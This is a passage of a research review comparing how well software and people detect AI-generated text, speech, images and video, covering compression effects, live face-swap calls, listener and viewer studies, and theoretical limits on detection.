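Liu and colleagues also tested four detectors on the same clips before and after compression. WaveRep, which looks for fine detail that generators leave in particular frequency bands, had an AUC of 0.93 on the uncompressed clips and close to 0.5 after five rounds. Compression barely changed D3's AUC, but it was only about 0.69 to begin with. Like the DF26 retraining test, WaveRep's score on uncompressed clips suggests that recent generators still leave evidence, though social media compression can erase it. Three in five test videos went through at least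 five rounds of compression, so the overall results are probably too pessimistic for a clip that someone has posted only once.

Liang and colleagues' own simulation of social media was even more damaging, cutting the average recall of the specially trained multimodal models from 46.0% to 1.4%. By contrast, Skyra-RL's AUC fell by only 0.06 in Liu and colleagues' compression test. The two simulations differ, but the choice of metric may also matter. Recall can collapse because hardly any fakes still score above a detector's threshold, while AUC barely changes because the detector still ranks clips in much the same order. In that case, recalibrating the threshold on reposted video might recover some of the lost recall.

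Detectors can also mistake real footage for generated video. D3's false positive rate was 39 percentage points higher on real clips with camera faults, such as unsteady autofocus or grain in low light, than on other real clips. These faults are common in phone videos. Skyra-RL's detection rate was 13 percentage points lower for fakes that showed war, crime, disasters or surveillance footage. Real footage of this kind is often blurry and chaotic, so a poor-quality fake looks normal.

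### Video with its soundtrack

DF26 and the two benchmarks of crisis and reposted clips have no sound, so they cannot test whether a detector would flag a genuine interview with a fake voice. *MOZAIC* (Raza, Hafez and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes four versions of every source clip, one for each combination of real or fake picture and real or fake soundtrack. The fake pictures include face swaps and fully generated frames, and the fake sound comes from voice conversion.

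Detectors trained on this collection scored up to 98.4%. When the researchers left the face-swap generator out of training, the best score fell to 78.3%. Sound gives a detector more evidence, but its performance still depends heavily on whether its training included the generator. A separate speech detector could check the soundtrack, although it would miss a fake video that uses a genuine recording.

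### Commercial detectors

*Fit for Purpose?* (2025) tested commercial tools on political deepfake images and videos. Four tools were less than 65% accurate, although several companies advertised accuracy above 98% or 99%.

More recent figures come from the vendor BitMind, whose detector uses one model for general video and another for faces (Miyachi and Uys). On social media clips from 2024, the general model caught 24% of the fakes at a false positive rate of 1%. On newer clips from generators such as Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, its AUC rose from 0.864 for the November 2025 version to 0.936 for the April 2026 version, which was trained on output from those generators.

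The April version also flagged 80.0% of 17,039 synthetic clips that participants in BitMind's competition made more than two months after its training ended. The image model flagged 92.3% in the equivalent test. The video set contains no genuine clips, so it can't be used to measure false alarms, but at the same threshold the general model wrongly flagged 14% of the genuine clips in the 2024 set. Still, 80% is much better than the free detectors' results would suggest for clips made after training.

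### Live video calls

Face-swap software can run during a video call, replacing the face in each frame from the attacker's webcam and sending the result to the meeting program as if it came from an ordinary camera. In 2024, news outlets reported that a finance worker had paid $25 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer.

An identity check can include a random request, such as asking the caller to turn their head or cover their mouth. A prepared recording can't respond, but a live face swap can because it copies the attacker's own movements. Completing the gesture is therefore weak evidence that the face is real, though the gesture may still cause visible errors in a face swap that a detector can find.

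In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) tested a frame-by-frame detector on 108 live sessions with six volunteers, 36 without a face swap and 72 with one. They made the swaps with two free tools, DeepFaceLive and FaceFusion, and the detector had not been trained on either. Its AUC was 0.878 while callers sat still and averaged 0.988 across the gestures they were asked to make.

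Some of that gain may have come from having more footage, since callers sat still for only two seconds and then performed between five and nine actions. Single types of gesture gave less impressive results. Turning or leaning the head seemed to help against both tools, but with only six volunteers the gain could be chance. Changing expression made no clear difference. Covering part of the face made FaceFusion harder to detect, lowering the AUC from 0.910 to 0.840, possibly because the researchers had switched on a feature that keeps hands and other objects in front of the swapped face.

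Callers also took longer to complete a gesture when using a face swap, with a median of 3.6 seconds for FaceFusion and 4.0 seconds for DeepFaceLive, compared with 3.1 seconds without one. Using delay alone to detect face swaps gave an AUC of 0.732 per session, but a slow connection could also delay a genuine caller.

The complete system, which also required callers to finish every gesture in time, missed two of the 72 attacks and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions. At those rates, if one caller in a thousand were an impostor, fewer than 1% of the people it rejected would be impostors. A bank could treat a rejection as a reason to call the customer back on a known number, but not as proof of fraud. The volunteers' video went from a browser to the researchers' own server, so the test doesn't show how well the method works after a meeting service has compressed the video.

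## How well do people tell generated content from the real thing?

People are somewhat better than chance at telling current synthetic speech and video from the real thing, at least when they know some items are fake. Results for images and text vary more. Untrained people can do worse than chance on AI-generated faces, while a few practised readers recognise machine-written articles almost without error.

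### What the reviews found

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (2024), a meta-analysis by Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, is the usual source for the claim that people can't spot fakes in any medium. It combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an average accuracy of about 55.5%, not significantly better than chance. People did best on audio, at 62%, but that figure comes from only eight results, and a preprint of the paper, *As good as chance*, gives it an interval of 38% to 83%. The researchers finished searching for papers in October 2024, so their analysis describes how well people detected the output of older generators.

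*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies published in 2025 and 2026. People did best on voices, then images, then text. All three voice results were significantly above 50%, compared with three of the seven image results and two of the 24 text results.

The ranking draws on only three voice studies, and the review has no category for video. The studies also differed too much for Ramos to calculate a pooled accuracy for each medium. The ranking therefore depends largely on how many results reached statistical significance, which is rare in small studies.

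Ramos made this problem worse by basing each confidence interval on the number of judges and ignoring how many items each one judged. In one study, two people who rated applications to a physical therapy programme recognised AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. With a sample size of two, the interval starts at about 33%, so even this result does not count as better than guessing. More than half of the text studies had 21 judges or fewer, while the smallest voice study had 36 listeners.

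Accuracy varied widely within each medium. In text studies, 576 readers of Hungarian stories were 66% accurate, while 20 university instructors who tried to identify machine translations were 28% accurate. In an image study, people identified 63.7% of AI pictures overall but only 29% of those from one generator, FLUX.1-dev.

### Separating skill from suspicion

The share of fakes that people catch depends on how suspicious they are as well as on what they notice. Someone who calls every clip fake will catch all the fakes. Psychologists therefore use a measure called d′ ("d-prime"), which is the distance between the average impression that synthetic items make and the average impression that genuine ones make, in standard deviations:

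d′ = *z*(share of fakes caught) − *z*(share of genuine items called fake)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A d′ of 0 means people can't tell generated content from real content. Someone who doesn't favour either answer is right 69% of the time at a d′ of 1, and 84% of the time at a d′ of 2.

In the DF26 viewer study, Shykula and colleagues collected 232 sessions from an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities. In each session, a volunteer judged 30 clips, half of them fake. Ten clips came from DF26 and ten from each of two older collections.

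The volunteers did better than chance at telling DF26's fakes from its genuine clips. They called 52.6% of the synthetic clips fake, compared with 24% of the genuine ones. If they had noticed no difference, the two rates would have been about the same. Shykula and colleagues describe the 52.6% as near chance, but 50% is the chance level only for someone who answers "fake" half the time. The volunteers' d′ was about 0.77, which is modest but well above zero. Under the usual assumptions, it is equivalent to an AUC of 0.71, about the same as the best of the nine off-the-shelf detectors on this set.

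One generator, LTX 2.3, made clips that viewers could not distinguish from real ones. When it animated the first frame of a genuine video, viewers called the result fake 25.2% of the time, almost exactly as often as they did for genuine clips. Three of the detectors had AUCs between 0.795 and 0.838 on the same generator, so software can find evidence in its clips that people can't see.

The opposite happened with Grok Imagine. People caught 76.5% of its clips, the highest rate for any generator in DF26, while eight of the nine detectors rated real footage as more likely to be fake than these clips. Each of these human rates is based on only about 100 answers, but the differences are large. Viewers and detectors evidently rely on different clues, so using both could catch fakes that either would miss alone.

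### Speech, and distrust of real recordings

For *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) ran the largest listening study so far, an online game in which 1,768 people judged whether English clips were genuine. Half of the clips were, and players learned after each answer whether they were right. The fakes came from 138 speech synthesis and voice conversion systems. They compared the results with those of a 2021 version of the game, which had 472 players and 13 systems.

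The table sets both versions beside the video study. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Material | Genuine items recognised | Fakes caught | Balanced accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, 2021 | 72.7% | 72.9% | 72.8% | 1.21 |
| Speech, 2026 | 64.1% | 71.2% | 67.7% | 0.92 |
| Video: Celeb-DF++ | 75.5% | 74.5% | 75.0% | 1.35 |
| Video: DeepSpeak v2 | 72.8% | 69.8% | 71.3% | 1.13 |
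| Video: DF26 | 76.0% | 52.6% | 64.3% | 0.77 |

Listeners' accuracy on fake speech hardly changed between 2021 and 2026, but their accuracy on genuine speech fell by 8.6 percentage points. Müller and Choong conclude that they are as good as before at hearing signs of synthesis but have become more suspicious of all recordings. The two warn that genuine audio could lose its value as evidence in journalism and in court, even when nobody has made a fake.

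The figures support only part of that conclusion. If listeners had only become more suspicious, they would also have caught more fakes, which would have partly made up for the extra false alarms. With their 2021 sensitivity and their 2026 rate of false alarms, they would have caught about 80% of the fakes, but they caught 71%, so they also got worse at telling real clips from fake ones. The increase in suspicion was fairly small. Given equal numbers of real and fake clips, they would have called 50% of them fake in 2021 and 54% in 2026.

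Even that increase may have another cause. The 2021 game used the 2019 ASVspoof collection, while the genuine clips in 2026 came from three other sources, including recordings of celebrities gathered from the web. Some of these clips may sound less natural. Both groups of players also chose to take part, so the groups may have differed.

The evidence that distrust is growing is even weaker for other media, because the other studies did not repeat a test over time. Many found that people lean towards believing what they see. On DF26, for example, viewers labelled about 62% of the clips real when only half were, and untrained judges of AI faces have a similar bias. People may be becoming more suspicious of genuine images and video, but nobody seems to have measured this well.

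The newest synthetic voices are harder to recognise as fake than synthetic voices overall. Listeners caught 61.3% of fakes from commercial services and 65.9% of those from systems that use a language model to predict audio tokens, compared with 75.4% of those from an older type of synthesiser. For commercial and language-model systems together, the rate was 65.4%, which gives a d′ of about 0.76. This is almost identical to the d′ for DF26, so when only these voices are counted, people no longer appear better at detecting fake speech than fake video.

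Müller and Choong showed difficult systems more often, which lowered the average for fakes. But they used the same rule in 2021, and it doesn't explain the difference between types of system. Their own detector, trained partly on internal data, was 94.5% accurate overall. (Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells both synthetic voices and a detector.)

### Voices in a scam call

A scam call gives listeners more to judge than an isolated sentence does. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 16 openings of scam calls to 22 people in the United States. Two synthetic voices and two hired speakers read the same scripts about bank fraud, unpaid tax, a lottery and a prize.

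The participants were right 37.5% of the time, which the researchers describe as worse than chance. But 50% is the wrong benchmark, because participants could also answer "unsure" and the researchers counted that as a mistake. A more useful measure is d′, which shows how well people distinguish synthetic clips from human ones, and it was close to zero. The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight synthetic clips and "AI" for five of the eight human ones.

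Listeners often treated pauses and filler words such as "um" as signs that a voice was human. The scripts for both kinds of voice included them, so they didn't help listeners tell the two apart. The hired speakers were reading lines, which may have made them sound less natural than real callers. The test used only four voices, too few to show how well people would do on scam calls in general.

Familiarity with a speaker may not help much either. Sun and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which listeners thought a cloned voice and the real speaker were the same person about 80% of the time, and correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated about 60% of the time. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people who knew a professor correctly identified the professor's cloned voice only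 37% of the time. A clone of a familiar person may be more convincing than an unfamiliar voice because it matches what the listener expects.

### Studies that compare several media

Accuracy can differ between separate studies because of their participants, instructions and generators, as well as the medium tested. Studies that test several media together partly avoid this problem. In *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (2023), Frank and colleagues asked more than 3,000 people to rate how believable they found human-made and machine-made items. Average accuracy was below 50% for images and no higher than 60% for the other media. In every country, participants thought most items were human-made, although half were machine-made.

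*As Good as a Coin Toss* (Cooke et al., 2025) found that people were close to chance at telling generated images, audio and video from real ones. They did somewhat better when a clip had both picture and sound than when it had only one. *Human vs. AI* (2024) reports 49% accuracy on images alone and cites a similar experiment that found 61%. This difference of 12 percentage points within one medium is about as large as many of the reported differences between media.

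In a more controlled comparison published in 2024, Matthew Groh and colleagues presented real and fabricated political speeches as transcripts, audio or video, so the content stayed the same while the medium changed. According to Sun and colleagues' summary of the results, people did worst with text alone, and found fakes with a synthetic voice harder to identify than fakes voiced by an actor imitating the politician.

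Readers in that experiment had to decide from a transcript whether a politician's speech was real. They could judge only whether the politician would have said those words, whereas listeners and viewers could also judge the delivery. The readers' worse results therefore do not show that people are bad at recognising machine-written prose.

These comparisons rank the media inconsistently. Images came last in the survey by Frank and colleagues, but Ramos placed them above text. Ramos put voice first, while Gohsen and colleagues describe it as one of the hardest media for people in earlier studies. Of the 12 listening studies they review, they list five with accuracies between 60% and 80% and six with lower ones, including 16% for clips that mixed real and synthetic speech.

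### Faces that look more real than photographs

People can do worse than chance at telling AI-generated faces from real ones. Researchers call this hyperrealism. A generator trained on many photographs tends to make faces that are more symmetrical and closer to average than real ones. People often take unusual features as a sign of AI, although real faces have more of them.

Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested whether people could tell real faces from faces generated by StyleGAN3, a GAN. When shown one of each side by side, ordinary participants correctly picked the synthetic face 42% of the time. Super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at remembering and matching faces, scored 54%, which was not significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

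Hyperrealism may be stronger in older people. University of Florida's *Deepfake faces appear "hyperreal." These brain scans may explain why* (2026) describes an experiment in which 126 adults rated 80 faces, half of them AI-generated. Both younger and older participants rated the AI faces as more real than the photographs, but the difference was larger among older participants. Müller and Choong found no meaningful relationship between age and the ability to detect AI-generated voices, but they could easily have missed a decline later in life because their participants were mostly young.

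### Training people to detect fakes

Gray and colleagues gave people about five minutes of training in spotting synthetic faces. The training pointed out errors such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, and included ten practice faces with feedback. Ordinary participants who had the training caught 51% of synthetic faces, compared with 31% among those who had not. But the trained participants were also more inclined to answer "fake" in general, and their d′ was still no better than zero. Trained super-recognisers reached a d′ of 0.74, but untrained super-recognisers also did better than ordinary participants, and the benefit of training did not differ significantly between the two groups.

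Training people to look for faults will also become less useful as generators improve. The Australian National University's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* notes that distorted teeth and glasses that merge into the face are now much less common. People who still look for these errors may trust a face simply because it has none.

Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), at the same university, tried a different method in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*. They trained 45 people to use their overall impression of a face. The participants rated around 100 faces on six qualities: distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. They knew which faces were synthetic, but had to work out for themselves how the qualities differed between synthetic and real faces.

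In *People can learn to spot AI faces*, Dawel, Mah and colleagues report that all 45 people who were trained to spot AI faces improved. The participants picked the AI face out of a group of three 40% of the time before training and 80% afterwards, compared with 33% expected from guessing. The test faces were not among those used in training, and people who took the test twice without training did not show the same gains. A Canadian team repeated the training and found an equally strong effect, and the training also worked online.

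Those results are impressive for about an hour of practice, but every synthetic face came from StyleGAN3, which dates from 2021. Many current image generators use diffusion instead, and their faces may not have the same average look. ANU's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* says the researchers still need to test whether the skill transfers to other generators. They also don't know how long it lasts. People trained on one generator could struggle with unfamiliar ones, as detectors do.

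Practice has helped less with speech. In Müller and Choong's game, accuracy was 67.0% in the first five rounds and 71.0% among people who had played more than 15, and it stopped improving after about 20. Only 136 players remained by round 50, and those who were doing badly could have left early, so the true gain may be smaller.

For other media, it is harder to tell how much people could learn. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) points out that most studies record only a person's first judgment of each item.

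### Skilled readers of AI text

People who often use language models for writing can become very good at recognising AI text without formal training. In 2025, Jenna Russell and colleagues asked people to label 300 English non-fiction articles as human or AI-written. The majority vote of five frequent users was wrong about only one article, even though some of the AI articles had been paraphrased or rewritten to seem more human. People who seldom used language models did little better than guessing.

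The readers looked for familiar vocabulary and predictable structure, and considered whether an article was original or too formal. These are features of a whole article, so the result may not apply to short posts. The five readers were also unusually skilled, and the articles came from models that are now about two years old. Still, their success suggests that machine-written text is not inherently difficult for people to recognise.

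Knowing the subject helps people recognise AI writing much less than experience with AI writing does. In the studies that Ramos reviewed, experienced surgeons correctly identified the authorship of research manuscripts 54% of the time, and readers of medical school applications were 56% accurate. German university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic passages. Many of these people knew what good writing in their field looked like, but that doesn't help much if a language model can produce it too.

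General experience with AI seems to make little difference to how well people spot generated images. *Human vs. AI* cites two studies that found no significant effect of earlier experience with AI-generated content. In the study that included FLUX.1-dev, neither using AI tools nor working in media or image editing had a significant effect. In the listening game, people who rated themselves as computer experts had a median accuracy of 72%, compared with about 67% for everyone else. Reading a lot of chatbot text may be better practice for spotting it, because much of it has a similar style.

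### Warnings, context and the medium

Within the same medium, warning people that they might encounter AI can change how well they detect it. In one experiment that Ramos reviewed, women had a text conversation with either a person or a chatbot. Those who knew beforehand that their partner might be an AI identified it correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not know. The experiment had only 21 participants, so the true effect could be much smaller.

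The table compares the size of several differences, each measured within one study.

| What differed | Task | Lower accuracy | Higher accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Rating human-made and AI items (Frank and colleagues) | Below 50% (images) | Up to 60% (other media) |
| Generator | Catching muted fake video (Shykula and colleagues) | 25.2% (LTX 2.3 from a first frame) | 76.5% (Grok Imagine) |
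| Generator | Catching fake speech (Müller and Choong) | 61.3% (commercial services) | 76.8% (flow-matching models) |
| Warning | Identifying a chat partner (from Ramos) | 52% (not warned) | 85% (warned) |
| Training | Picking one AI face from three (Dawel and colleagues) | 40% (before) | 80% (after) |

The comparison somewhat understates the effect of the medium. The generators in the table are close to the best and worst in their studies, and extremes differ more than averages do. The training was also designed to produce a large effect. Even so, the generator, a warning or an hour of practice can each affect how well people detect fakes more than the differences between media that researchers have measured so far. Knowing only that an item is a video or a voice recording therefore doesn't help much in predicting whether a person will recognise it as fake.

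Gohsen and colleagues played real and cloned voices of newsreaders to 30 people and found that distracting them with a simple memory task did not generally make them less accurate at telling the two apart. In a second experiment, the participants did better when the researchers also showed related news footage. The footage did not show the newsreader, so it isn't clear why they did better. Practice from the first experiment is one possible explanation.

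Participants in most of these studies, including the distracted listeners, knew they were looking for fakes. Someone scrolling through a feed or answering the phone usually has no such warning and may not consider whether the content is real. If the small chat experiment is a reliable guide, people catch fewer fakes in everyday life than they do in tests, whatever the medium.

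## Does the gap differ systematically between media, and why?

The gap differs between media, but not in a fixed order. Software does best on long, unaltered text and, in most tests, worst on video. People's results vary too much with the generator and the judge to rank the media reliably. How recently a detector was trained and how much the material has been altered usually matter more than the medium, although the medium affects both.

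### Three media in one test

Most of the evidence comes from separate studies of each medium, but *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied the same procedure to video, audio and images, though not text. It used material that people had flagged as possibly fake in 2024, either on social media or through TrueMedia.org, a free checking service. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites, with recordings in 52 languages.

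The researchers tested three free detectors for each medium, retrained them on 60% of the collection, and tested them again on the rest. They also tested 22 commercial models as they stood in December 2024. The table gives AUCs.

| Medium | Free detectors, on their original tests | Free detectors, on this collection | Best free detector after retraining | Three best commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
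| Video | 0.87 to 0.96 | 0.50 to 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.79, 0.70, 0.64 |
| Audio | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.43 to 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.93, 0.93, 0.90 |
| Images | 0.94 to 0.99 | 0.52 to 0.56 | 0.56 or 0.73 | 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 |

(Two of the paper's tables disagree about one retrained image detector, so the best image score could be either figure.)

Chandra and colleagues say the free detectors lost 50% of their AUC on video, 48% on audio and 45% on images, but the scores in their table give 41% for video. The correction changes little, because guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a detector that falls from nearly 1 to about 0.5 is almost useless. The free detectors failed in all three media, so their scores can't show which medium is hardest.

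The commercial models are more informative. Even the third-best audio model beat the best video model, and only one video model scored above 0.70.

However, the audio scores are probably too high. The researchers labelled recordings by their source when they could trace it. Otherwise, they called a recording fake only if it sounded wrong and at least two commercial detectors flagged it. They excluded recordings they couldn't label, so a fake that fooled the commercial detectors was likely to be left out of the test.

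The difference between images and video is more trustworthy because the labels for images didn't depend on detectors, but some of it may come from the kinds of fakes in the collection. The free detectors were 31% less accurate on videos that mixed real and fake faces than on other videos. Retraining reduced that deficit to 17%. On videos with an altered object or body instead of an altered face, the deficit grew from 17% to 35% after retraining.

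Miyachi and Uys later ran BitMind's April 2026 detectors on the same material. The AUC was 0.915 for images (95% CI 0.893 to 0.932) and 0.822 for video (0.791 to 0.848), and the intervals do not overlap. But on their sets of fakes from newer generators, the order reversed, with 0.936 for video and 0.902 for images. The order of images and video can therefore change with the fakes that testers happen to collect. The reversal doesn't prove that video has become easier to detect, because the newer image and video sets came from different generators.

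### Words, voice and face in the same call

*The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (Barrington, Bohacek and Farid, 2026) compares media more directly by testing text, audio and video from the same calls. The researchers paired 200 paid participants with AI agents for video calls, without telling the participants beforehand that they would be talking to an AI. Each agent combined a language model, a synthetic voice and an animated face, and was told to present itself as human. Afterwards the researchers separated the two speakers, transcribed what each had said, and ran off-the-shelf detectors on the transcripts, audio and video.

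On calls made with the avatar company HeyGen, the lowest equal error rate was 8% for text, 23% for audio and 33% for video. On calls made with Tavus, text and audio were much closer, at 23% and 26%. The text result depends on a single detector, Desklib, since the other two text detectors did no better than guessing. The people in these calls spoke without a script, and unscripted speech may be easier than an essay to tell from a language model's output.

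On the HeyGen calls, the picture was the hardest part for software to identify as synthetic, but participants found it the least convincing. They rated the picture unrealistic more often than the sound or the conversation. The sound had the highest ratings overall, although the conversation had the largest share of "very realistic" ratings. When the researchers asked what had given the agent away, the most common answers were unnatural movement (18.0%), the tone and pattern of the voice (16.1%) and facial expression (11.3%).

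This is the best evidence that software and people rank the media differently, but it comes from one type of product. The agents took an average of 3.79 seconds to reply, against about a quarter of a second in ordinary English conversation, and their faces had to move in real time. A video made in advance has neither limitation. Although 80.5% of participants said they had noticed within ten seconds, the question was worded as if everyone had noticed at some point, and some may have overstated how quickly they did.

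### The best current results side by side

The table sets the best recent software results beside typical results for people. Music has no row because the human studies cover only speech.

| Medium | Software | Software's test | People | People's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 96.7% of AI texts caught, 0.00% of human texts flagged (Pangram 4.1, from Desai and colleagues) | Documents averaging 751 words, with AI text left unedited | 58% accuracy (Ramos) | Essays, manuscripts and application statements, mostly judged by small panels |
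| Speech | 98.5% accuracy (*Teffic-Audio*) | 14 public test sets from 2024 or earlier | 67.7% balanced accuracy (Müller and Choong) | Clips from 138 systems, with feedback after each answer |
| Images | AUC of 0.997 on clean images, 0.972 on distorted ones (Gushchin and colleagues) | 42 generators, some of them familiar to the winning detector | 42% accuracy (Gray and colleagues) to 63.7% of fakes caught (Ramos) | Pairs of faces at the low end, landscapes and buildings at the high end |
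| Video | AUC of 0.936 (Miyachi and Uys) | Recent generators that the detector had trained on | 64.3% balanced accuracy (Shykula and colleagues) | Muted five-second clips of people speaking |

The software column doesn't support a full ranking, because text, speech and clean images all score close to the maximum and each score uses a different measure. The speech detector was also tested on older fakes than the others were, and nobody has run it on the newer voices in VoxENES. The video score is the lowest of the four and comes from a vendor testing its own product. A higher score may be possible, because no published video detector has been trained as extensively as the best image detectors.

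The figures for human detection are even less comparable. The 58% for text is an average, weighted by sample size, of studies in which readers judged an author's competence as well as authorship, and most of these studies had few readers. The 42% for images comes from faces made by a 2021 generator that tends to produce unusually average-looking people, so it is weak evidence of how well people detect generated pictures of streets or food.

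Human results for video also vary too much for one number to represent the medium. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people judged clips of historical scenes, films and nature, and were right 60% of the time. They recognised 79% of clips that a model had animated from a still image, but only 43% of clips made from text alone. But animating a still image produced some of the hardest fakes in DF26, where viewers caught just 25.2% of the clips that LTX 2.3 had made from a real first frame.

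These results only partly support the idea that text is easiest for software and hardest for people. Text is easiest for software when the documents are long, undisguised and in English. In the review by Ramos, people did worst on text, and the only result reliably below chance came from a study in which 565 people judged whether social media posts were written by humans or bots. But participants in the call experiment rated the voice, not the conversation, the most realistic overall. Untrained judges also did worse than chance on synthetic faces, and five frequent users of language models mislabelled only one of 300 articles. Text may be the hardest medium for people who rarely read chatbot prose and among the easiest for those who read it daily.

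### How much real and synthetic material overlap

A theoretical limit on detection helps explain why AI-generated content in a medium could be easy to detect now and become hard to detect later. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) proves that the performance of the best possible detector depends on the total variation distance between human and machine-made text.

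To see what TV measures, take any yes-or-no property of a text, such as "contains the word *delve*". Compare the share of AI texts that have the property with the share of human texts that have it. TV is the largest difference that any property, however complicated, could produce:

TV = max over *E* of |P(AI text has property *E*) − P(human text has property *E*)|

If the two kinds of text are statistically identical, TV is 0. If they never overlap, it is 1.

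"This detector flags the text" is itself a property, so a detector's recall can't exceed its false positive rate by more than TV. Applying that limit at every threshold and adding up the area under the resulting curve gives the bound:

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a total variation distance (TV) of 0.2, no detector could have an AUC above 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. If a teacher allowed a false positive rate of only 1%, the detector could catch at most 21% of AI essays. An AUC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55.

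Sadasivan and colleagues argue that better language models imitate people more closely, which would shrink TV and make detection steadily harder. They acknowledge that nobody can measure TV precisely for real text, because there are too many possible texts. Their evidence comes from two simplified cases, one using small networks trained on artificial three-token sequences and the other comparing four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 model, with its vocabulary sorted into five groups. In both cases, the larger models had a smaller TV.

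Current assistants do not fit that trend. Pangram's recall in the large comparison exceeded its false positive rate by 96.7 percentage points, so the TV between the human and AI documents in that test must be about 0.97 or more. This is probably because labs no longer train their products only to imitate human writing. Base models do imitate it, and Pangram rarely flagged their output. The theory may therefore be right about imitation even if the forecast is wrong for products with their own style.

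The proof works for any two kinds of material, so it covers sound and pictures too. Turning the bound around gives the smallest TV that is consistent with a measured AUC:

TV ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUC))

The winning image detector's AUC of 0.997 on clean images implies a TV of at least 0.92, and its AUC of 0.972 on distorted images implies a TV of at least 0.76. BitMind's AUC of 0.936 on video implies a TV of at least 0.64. These figures apply only to the test sets, and any shortcut, such as a difference in file format, inflates them.

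A low score, by contrast, puts no upper limit on total variation (TV), because the detector may be bad. Most of the detectors in DF26 performed close to chance, yet a retrained one reached an AUC of 0.968 on Grok Imagine's clips. There is therefore no theoretical reason yet to think that video is inherently harder to detect than text. In theory, any medium could become hard to detect if its generators matched real material closely enough.

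### When more material helps

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) replied that the limit applies to a single sample. Someone who suspects that an account is a bot can collect hundreds of its posts. If the posts are independent, the total variation distance between collections of human and AI posts approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow, even when single posts are hard to tell apart.

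Suppose 20% of AI posts contain a phrase that people never use, and AI and human posts are otherwise identical. The TV is 0.2, and a detector that looks for the phrase has an AUC of 0.6. With ten independent AI posts from the same account, the chance that at least one contains the phrase is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, and the AUC rises to about 0.95.

Differences are usually subtler than a telltale phrase. Chakraborty and colleagues put the number of samples needed on the order of

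(1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − target AUC))

so halving TV means collecting four times as much. For the example above, the formula gives about 73 posts instead of ten. It is safest to read it as an amount that is enough in difficult cases, not as a minimum.

The argument is weakest in assuming that samples are independent. If one prompt produced all of an account's posts, so that the phrase appears in either all of them or none, the tenth post adds no evidence beyond the first. A second version of the theorem allows for related samples but requires more of them as the dependence grows. The argument also assumes that every sample has the same origin, which is not true of an essay that a student and a model wrote together.

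In experiments with GPT-2 and other early models, existing detectors improved from an AUC of around 0.5 to 0.9 as passages grew longer. In another test, giving a simple classifier two passages instead of one raised its AUC from 0.73 to 0.97. If the passages' scores were independent and normally distributed, the second passage should have raised the AUC to only about 0.81, so something else about the paired test may have made it easier.

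The four media provide different amounts of evidence for detection, depending on how much of an item varies independently rather than on its file size. A 750-word document contains dozens of sentences, each with its own word choices. A five-second video clip has more than a hundred frames, but neighbouring frames are nearly the same, so most of them add little new evidence. The number of items available also matters. A bot's account contains many documents, but a faked receipt is a single image, and a teacher often has only one essay.

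### What ordinary handling removes

Text has an advantage over the other media because copying it preserves every character. An essay can pass through email, a word processor and a plagiarism checker, and the detector still receives the words the model generated. Sound, images and video usually go through lossy compression, which saves space by discarding fine detail that people are unlikely to notice, but many detectors look for traces of generation in that detail.

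Speech detectors lose little accuracy over telephone lines if they were trained on such audio. Selvarajan and colleagues report that Neural Defend's detector was at least 99.69% accurate under all 12 codec and telephone conditions of the ASVspoof 5 test, although this is the vendor's own result. Background music seems to reduce accuracy more. On the 2024 recordings, retrained detectors were about 18% less accurate when music was playing, and they missed many more fakes. People who make fake clips often add music, so this weakness matters on social media.

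Resizing and recompression are the main changes that make AI-generated images harder to detect. Cropping should do less harm because it leaves the remaining pixels unchanged, but it can remove the only AI-generated part. Overlaid text may also interfere with detection. In the 2024 test, retrained image detectors were 9% less accurate on images with captions or other writing. The best current detector still had an AUC of 0.972 after up to five distortions, so ordinary handling does not necessarily prevent detection.

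Detection accuracy falls most for video, because platforms compress it again each time somebody reposts it. Five rounds of compression reduced the detector WaveRep to near chance. No published result shows a video detector withstanding repeated compression as well as the best image detectors do. This could reflect weaker training as much as evidence lost to compression, since few teams have trained video detectors on repeatedly compressed clips.

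Text is more vulnerable when somebody wants to hide its origin. Rewording changes the word choices that a detector relies on but largely preserves the meaning. Sadasivan and colleagues used one language model to paraphrase another's output up to five times, which took about 36 seconds for a 300-token passage. DetectGPT's AUC fell from 0.965 to 0.252, and human raters gave 70% of the paraphrases a good score for preserving the content. The detectors in that study are old, but a commercial disguising tool that Karr and colleagues tried in 2026 also cut Pangram's detection rate from about 97% to a few per cent.

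Chakraborty and colleagues found that paraphrasing lowered detection by about 15%, but that longer passages were still easier to detect, which offset some of the loss. Milder rewriting also makes detection harder. *DetectZoo* found that detectors based on word probabilities dropped to near chance when a model had rewritten or polished a human text, but did much better when the model had written the text from scratch.

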